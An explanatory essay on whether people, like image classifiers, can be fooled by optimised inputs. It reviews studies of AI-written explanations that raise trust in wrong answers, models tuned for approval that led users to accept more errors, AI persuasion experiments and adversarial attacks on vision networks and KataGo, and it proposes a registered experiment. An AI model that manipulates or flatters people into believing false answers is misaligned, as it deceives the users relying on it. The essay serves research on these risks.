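In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) looked for wording that makes people trust wrong answers. Their budget was ordinary and a review board approved the study, but a language model wrote the explanations, so new stimuli cost almost nothing. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 multiple-choice questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and 30 of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they had based it on.

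When people relied on the explanation, as they did about 65% of the time, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. People who said they relied on their own knowledge distinguished right from wrong answers better, with average trust of 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The first pair of figures is less alarming than it looks, because people who know nothing about a medical question can't tell a false explanation from a true one, however it is worded, and 4.5 is only slightly above the middle of the scale. The study also measured trust, but not whether anyone acted on it.

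The search covered 126 combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. The strongest used step-by-step reasoning, citations and statistics, a neutral tone and visual emphasis, and raised trust in wrong answers by 0.91 points over right ones. But if the 6,150 ratings of wrong answers were spread evenly, each combination received about 49, and the highest of 126 noisy averages is usually high partly by chance. Flattery did worse than a neutral tone in most subjects, so people may enjoy a flattering chatbot without finding its answers more credible.

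### What these searches were looking for

| Case | Looser limit | What the search aimed to increase | People | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's A/B tests | Cost, consent | Revenue and use | Unpaid users in very large numbers | Successes mostly 0.1% to 1.0%, one of 12% |
| Facebook's feed | Cost, consent, review | Nothing (fixed comparison) | Several hundred thousand | At most 0.02 standard deviations |
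| Dark patterns | Cost and review, for the companies that developed them | Sign-ups | About 2,000 in the test | 11.3% rose to 25.8% or 41.9% |
| Wen and colleagues | Cost, by using a reward model | Approval | 45 | 18 to 24 points more wrong answers accepted |
| GPT-4o update | Cost, review | Approval, among other things | Up to 500 million a week | Unpublished |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Cost | Change of opinion | 76,977 | 15.9 points for the best combination |
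| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Cost | Change of opinion, donations | 6,923 | 4.6 points more than elite debaters |
| Fan and colleagues | None, but free stimuli | Trust in wrong answers | 205 | 4.53, against 4.59 for right answers |

Some of these effects are large, and all concern what people choose, believe or approve of. None comes from anything like the faint change that makes a network classify a photograph of bananas as a crocodile. One reading is that people have no such weakness. Searches with far larger budgets than any vision laboratory's found tedious forms, flattery and long lists of facts, which salespeople have used for centuries.

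Sohl-Dickstein (2023) helped to run the experiment in which people chose the targeted category 52% of the time. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, he treats this small effect as a reason to worry about much stronger manipulation. He thinks he would not have "a chance" against a system that used his online history to generate video, sound and text for his particular brain. The persuasion studies give this fear little support so far, because personalisation added so little. But the models in those studies used only text and a few personal details, far less than he describes.

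A stronger objection to the reassuring reading is that nobody in the table was looking for faint changes to pictures. Companies do test pictures, and Netflix has described comparing several images for the same title to find the one that gets the most people to press play, but those images were visibly different. A photograph that makes a shoe look slightly nicer is also much more useful to a shop than one that makes customers mistake the shoe for a handbag.

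A platform of ChatGPT's size would have enough users to search for pictures that fool people, though no company is known to have tried. Detecting that people choose one answer 52% of the time rather than 50% takes about 4,900 trials, so if 500 million weekly users each judged one picture, the platform could run about 102,000 comparisons a week. It would still have to ask users what they saw, because clicks mostly show what people want.

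A company may have tried and kept quiet. Companies need not publish their experiments, and Facebook's experience gave them a reason not to. In 2014, a group of ethicists led by Michelle Meyer warned in *Nature* that condemning the emotion study would drive such research underground. Outsiders have since learned about some company practices through leaks and lawsuits. In 2021, former employee Frances Haugen released thousands of Facebook's internal documents. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon over how it signed people up for Prime, and revealed that staff had called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic poem. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in 2025.

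These disclosures were about outrage, teenagers' wellbeing and subscriptions. A large secret programme of perceptual attacks would probably have leaked too, but a few engineers who found a 3% effect on how people see a product might never have told anybody.

Researchers who publish their results also withhold some data. Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example conversations from their 2026 experiments, partly because the transcripts contain personal data and partly because someone could use them, together with the record of whose mind changed, to train a more persuasive model.

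## How much of the record reflects the limits and how much reflects people

No published experiment is known to have made people mistake a photograph of bananas for a crocodile by changing each pixel value by at most 1%. People may not have this weakness, or they may have it and nobody has been able to search well enough to find it.

### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos predict that nobody will ever make such a picture. They argue that people recognise objects mainly by shape, and that tiny changes can't move an object's outline much. In an earlier experiment, Geirhos and others had combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People almost always answered "cat". Networks trained on ImageNet went by the surface 57% to 83% of the time, depending on their design. An attacker can disturb fine surface patterns without changing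 the outline.

Wichmann and Geirhos write that they would love to be proved wrong, and they describe a convincing test. People would look straight at a picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile", with no pixel value changed by more than 1% of its range. The experiment by Elsayed and colleagues doesn't meet these conditions. Its volunteers saw the pictures for about 70 milliseconds, partly outside the centre of their gaze, sorted related things such as cats and dogs, and got only about 75% right to begin with.

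The test has no threshold for the share of people who would have to answer "crocodile", and one picture might not settle the matter anyway. Attackers can alter practically any photograph so that a network puts it in any category they choose. A single unusual picture of a banana that people called a crocodile would refute the specific prediction, but people would still be far more robust than networks.

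*Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives some support to the argument from shape. It describes networks trained using responses from the brain's visual areas. These networks relied more on shape than ordinary networks and withstood attacks better, especially when the responses came from higher visual areas. However, some other feature of the brain's responses could have produced both changes.

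But relying on shape isn't enough to make a network safe. Wichmann and Geirhos list CLIP among the networks with a more human-like preference for shape, and the label-only attacks of Xu and colleagues fooled it on most pictures. A commenter under Zack M. Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that a much larger network, which goes by shape 87% of the time compared with 96% for people, still has adversarial examples, but that they look less strange. The comment gives no test results. If it is right, people would need some protection besides their preference for shape, unless the nine-point difference matters a great deal.

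### The argument that the results are only lower bounds

Gaziv and colleagues call their success rates lower bounds because their surrogate is an imperfect copy of human vision. Writers on AI safety forums go further, arguing that nobody can run an adversarial optimiser over a human mind and that people's apparent robustness has therefore never been properly tested.

A common example is KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any person. It looked very hard to beat until Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against a frozen copy of it. In their work, first released in 2022, the opponent could play as many games as it needed and use KataGo's network to predict its moves. It won more than 97% of its games, mostly by leading KataGo into blunders that a decent amateur would avoid. Human experts then learned the strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

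Researchers can't wipe a Go champion's memory after each game and play them a million times, so a bizarre strategy that beats champions could exist even though they seldom lose to one. However, a champion who lost to such a strategy would remember it and play differently next time. Memory makes these experiments harder, but it also protects people outside the laboratory, so some of what looks like a limit on research is a real part of human robustness.

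Researchers have had better access to monkeys than to people. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from small groups of sites, typically ten, in the part of the macaque brain that handles object recognition. On the first day they measured the sites' responses to ordinary photographs. Overnight they fitted a network to those responses and used it to alter new photographs, which they showed the monkeys on the second day.

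The changes were barely visible. One site fired between 54 and 294 times a second in response to unaltered photographs, depending on the picture, and averaged 514 for the altered versions. Neighbouring sites hardly changed. The network generally overestimated the effects but predicted fairly well which patterns of activity would be easiest to produce.

This is good evidence that faint changes can have large effects deep in a primate's visual system, if the attacker can fit a surrogate to that particular animal. It isn't evidence that the monkeys saw anything different, because their only task was to keep their eyes still, and recognising an object depends on far more neurons than ten sites can pick up.

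Each person's visual system may also have its own adversarial weaknesses, a suggestion Nikolaus Kriegeskorte made in 2015 and Reznik and colleagues revive. Such weaknesses would stay hidden because experimenters can hardly target one individual. Reznik and colleagues' own four networks illustrate how this could happen. The networks matched people's answers 65% to 72% of the time on pictures designed for other networks, but only about half the time on pictures designed for them. The method itself accounts for some of that drop, but experimenters have tested people almost entirely on pictures designed to fool something else.

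### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose an experimenter draws n altered pictures at random from some large set and none of them fools people. If a share p of the whole set would have worked, the chance of drawing no successes is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer for a large n is

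p ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 pictures fail, the experimenter can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of the set would work. This assumes they can tell whether each picture worked, which takes many trials if the effect is weak.

A limit of 0.3% still allows for an enormous number of successful pictures, and an optimiser needs to find only one. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a change of at most 1% moves each value up or down by no more than two steps, which leaves five possible values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so it has 5¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible versions, or about 1 followed by 105,215 zeros. If 0.3% of them worked, the number of successful pictures would still have more than 105,000 digits.

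Successes can also be extremely rare yet close to almost every starting point. Davis describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which a network learned to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, in a space with many dimensions. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, so by the 3/n rule its error rate was at most about 3 in 10 million. But the boundary it had learned was slightly squashed and crossed the spheres in places, so the network got some points wrong.

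The geometry explains why an optimiser could reach them. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a random point's position along any one axis has a standard deviation of about 1/√500, or 0.045. Suppose that the errors fill a cap at one end of an axis that covers 3 in 10 million of the surface. The cap begins about five standard deviations from the middle, so half of all points lie within

5 × 0.045 ≈ 0.22

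of an error, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. If the errors had any other shape and covered the same area, they would be at least as close to a typical point. Photographs don't lie evenly on a sphere, so the figures don't carry over to vision, but they show why sampling is a poor guide to what a search can do.

People still recognise objects after random changes as large as those in the main experiments of Gaziv and colleagues, but the optimised changes in those experiments altered most answers.

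Wichmann and Geirhos warn vision scientists against claiming that networks can never do a task because one particular network failed to learn it. One success proves that the task is possible, but a failure only shows that this attempt failed. The same reasoning applies to attempts to fool people.

A failed search still counts for something if the search was a good one. Let s be the chance that it would have found the weakness if there was one. Then

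odds after the failure = odds before × (1 − s)

If a search had a 90% chance of finding a weakness if one existed, its failure cuts the odds that the weakness exists by a factor of ten, whereas with a 5% chance the failure barely changes them. Interpreting a null result on people therefore requires an estimate of that chance, and the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues gives some idea of it.

### The same experiment with a different surrogate

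Gaziv and colleagues made their pictures with four versions of the ResNet-50 network that differed only in how much adversarial training they had. The starting photographs, task, participant pool and ethics protocol were the same for all four. At an ℓ2 budget of 30, pictures from the ordinary network hardly affected people, while those from the best version changed most of their answers.

The quality of the surrogate must have been the limit that mattered at this size of change, because cost, fatigue, consent and ethics review stayed the same and so can't explain the difference. Anyone who had tried only the ordinary network, a search with a very low s, would have concluded that people were robust to changes of this size.

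If this inference is right, the same contrast should appear when the aim is to help people instead of fooling them, and it does. *L-WISE* (2024) describes altering pictures of 16 kinds of animal to make them easier to recognise. Changes made with an adversarially trained network improved people's accuracy, but changes made with a network trained with CutMix, which pastes pieces of pictures together, gave no significant improvement. This isn't a fully independent test, because some of the networks came from Gaziv and colleagues. But it rules out the idea that adversarially trained networks affect people only by damaging pictures more.

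More adversarial training doesn't always make a better surrogate. Gaziv and colleagues measured how large a change had to be before people chose the intended wrong animal more than 10% of the time. Changes made using the network trained against changes of size 3 had to reach size 9, while those made using the network trained against changes of size 10 had to reach size 11. A surrogate's quality presumably depends on how closely its weaknesses match people's.

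A defender of human robustness can use the sceptic's objection that the better surrogate had drawn a bird on top of a dog, so people who reported a bird were right. Bartoldson and colleagues offer some support for this. Of the 2,629 tiny photographs that fooled their best network, they judged 727 invalid, using answers from three team members and GPT-4. In about 284 of those (39%), most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network, and the pictures do seem to show the wrong object. On this view, the surrogate limited what researchers knew about the border between two categories, and people made no errors when a picture crossed it.

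That answer is a strong one, but the earlier null results had suggested that changes of this size don't affect people's reports, and that was false whether or not the new reports count as mistakes. The 284 pictures were a by-product of attacking a network, and Bartoldson and colleagues also note that their figures don't show how people would do if someone attacked them directly.

Does the lesson extend to the much smaller changes in the crocodile test? The largest change that the test allows has an ℓ2 norm of

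0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.9

on the scale used by Gaziv and colleagues, which is about an eighth of the 30 that produced their main results and less than half of the 9 at which people began to choose the target. They also tested a budget of 5, which leaves room for every change that the crocodile test allows and many more. People chose the intended animal less than 10% of the time, even though they saw each picture for 200 milliseconds at the centre of their gaze, and even though a dog is closer to a cat than a banana is to a crocodile.

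A better surrogate might fool people with smaller changes. People needed a change about twice as large to make as many errors as a second network of the surrogate's kind. If a perfect surrogate closed that gap, and if the same factor applied to targeted changes, people might begin to choose the target at a budget of about 4.5. That is still slightly above 3.9, and people would choose the target only 10% of the time. This rough extrapolation from one set of experiments nevertheless favours Wichmann and Geirhos. The evidence that poor surrogates hid people's responses is strong for visible changes and weak for tiny ones.

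### Which limits matter for which exploits

For other kinds of exploit, the surrogate may matter less than the limits on experiments with people. The table gives a judgement of how much each limit restricts the search.

| Kind of exploit | Cost | Fatigue | Consent | Ethics review | Quality of surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny image changes | Tight if answers steer the search | Moderate | Loose | Loose | Tight |
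| Visible image changes | Loose | Loose | Loose | Loose | Moderate |
| Emotion and preference | Loose for strong reactions, tight for weak ones | Moderate | Moderate | Loose for liking, tight for distress | Moderate |
| Belief | Tight | Loose | Tight | Moderate | Moderate |
| Bodily reactions | Tight, except with known patients | Loose | Tight | Very tight | Tight |

**Tiny image changes.** Ethics review has almost nothing to do with why the record has no tiny change that makes people see a banana as a crocodile. Looking at pictures of bananas is harmless, and the experimenter can tell participants the two possible answers without spoiling the test. If the pictures are made in advance, a few hundred people are enough to test them, and the main obstacle is the surrogate, the model that stands in for people when the pictures are made. If people's answers steer the search, the main obstacle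 is cost, because the first changes found will have weak effects and each comparison may need thousands of trials. Lapses of attention would raise the cost but would not hide a strong effect.

The limits explain little of what remains unknown about visible image changes. With a good surrogate, the effects are large enough for a modest online study to measure. Boards have approved such studies as minimal risk and would have reason to object only if the pictures were upsetting. The surrogate may miss some ways of shifting an image from one category to another, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about how many.

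**Emotion and preference.** People have strong views about which faces look trustworthy, so searching for such a face costs little and needs no deception. Mood is harder to study. People who know a picture is meant to make them sad may report sadness to be helpful, and the tenth sad picture probably has less effect than the first, even if the viewer is still alert. Surrogates can learn ordinary tastes from ratings, but they have few examples of extreme distress to learn from because ethics boards rightly stop experimenters from collecting them. Weak findings about preference are therefore some evidence about people, but weak findings about terror mostly reflect the point at which experimenters had to stop.

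In research on changing beliefs, cost and consent are both tight limits because each person can give only one unsuspecting answer. Fatigue hardly matters, since one conversation ends before anyone tires. Ethics boards allow persuasion on many political topics but would be unlikely to allow a search for the most convincing false medical advice. Yet researchers have had their largest budgets for persuasion, and training on tens of thousands of conversations added only a few points. So the modest results for openly argued political opinions probably reflect people more than the limits. There is much less evidence about deception by someone the victim trusts, or about manipulation that lasts for years.

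**Bodily reactions.** Every limit except fatigue restricts this search. An ethics board would stop it at the first signs of harm, an honest consent form would deter the people most at risk, and a sample of ordinary size would include hardly any of them. Broadcasters' software can check a video for known dangers, but a surrogate that could discover new ones would need examples of people falling ill. We can therefore infer almost nothing about whether stronger exploits exist from the lack of published ones.

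### Attacks that nobody reported

The published record also includes only some of the experiments that people have run. Journals prefer positive results, and authors often don't write up failures. In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Part of the gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

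If teams have tried to fool people with faint changes and given up, people are harder to fool than the literature suggests. Such failures are hard to publish because they would surprise nobody. Gaziv and colleagues did publish an ordinary network's failure to fool people, but as the comparison for a success.

Selective publication also exaggerates small effects. Suppose an attack raises the rate at which people choose the target from 50% to 51%, and several teams test it with 1,000 trials each. A team can call its result statistically reliable only if people choose the target in at least 53.1% of trials. If only reliable results are published, every published success will overstate the effect at least threefold. The small effect that Veerabadran and colleagues measured is less open to this doubt, because it appeared in several versions of the task with more than a thousand people.

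Successes can also go unpublished, and not only inside companies. A researcher who finds a dangerous exploit may decide not to publish it, and an ethics board may stop a study just as it starts to work. Unpublished successes are most likely in research on persuasion, preference and bodily harm. With faint changes to photographs, failures are more likely than successes to go unpublished, because a success would be harmless, surprising and good for a career. Selective publication therefore adds a little support to the crocodile conjecture and makes the record on other exploits harder to trust.

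### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The two sides disagree about what a better search would find, so the obvious step is to run one on people and networks under the same conditions. Before starting, the experimenters would register the whole plan, including the stopping rule, and a journal would agree to publish the results whatever they were.

1. The experimenters draw the starting photographs and wrong categories by lot, so that nobody can pick an easy banana. They agree with sceptics on what counts as a success, for instance half of all new viewers answering "crocodile".
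2. They use the best available surrogates to make faint changes of at most 1% per pixel, and show the pictures under the conditions that Wichmann and Geirhos set.
3. They retrain the surrogates on people's answers, make new pictures and repeat this for, say, 20 rounds.
4. After each round, they test the best pictures on people who have seen none of the earlier ones. They include the same changes turned upside down as a control.
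5. They plot the success rate against the total number of trials so far.

Wei and colleagues give some reason to think retraining could work. Retraining one of their networks on the group's answers made it much better at predicting which handwritten digits people would disagree about, raising the rank correlation from 0.08 to 0.74. But their digits were ambiguous. People's answers to a plain photograph of bananas would carry much less information, because in the early rounds nearly everyone would say "banana". The experimenters would probably need to start with larger changes, or ask which of two pictures looks more like a crocodile, and shrink the changes as the surrogate improved.

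The experiment would need 5,000 people, each completing 100 of its 500,000 trials. At five seconds a trial and $12 an hour, wages would come to about $8,300. Each person would do one short session, so fatigue would be manageable, and an ethics board could approve the procedure once.

The experimenters would then run the same search, again with 500,000 trials, against several networks they had kept out of the first search. For a fair comparison, the search must have no access to the target network's gradients. The network's answers should also be as unreliable as a person's, so the experimenters should draw them at random from the network's own probabilities and mix in some pure guesses. Otherwise one query to the network could provide as much information as thousands of trials with people.

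The target should also differ from the surrogates about as much as people do. That seems achievable, because the 17 extra networks that Reznik and colleagues tested agreed with each other 67.2% of the time and with people 67.3% of the time. Those figures come from unusual pictures, so the experimenters would have to check the match on their own photographs. The experimenters should include ordinary networks as well as adversarially trained ones, since everyone agrees that ordinary networks are easy to fool.

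If the search fooled the networks after 50,000 trials but still failed to fool people after 500,000, it would be hard to blame the trial budget. If it fooled neither, the budget was too small, and the null result on people would be very weak evidence. A success rate on people that was still rising when the trials ran out would be a reason to run more, and a picture that most new viewers called a crocodile would refute the prediction about the bananas.
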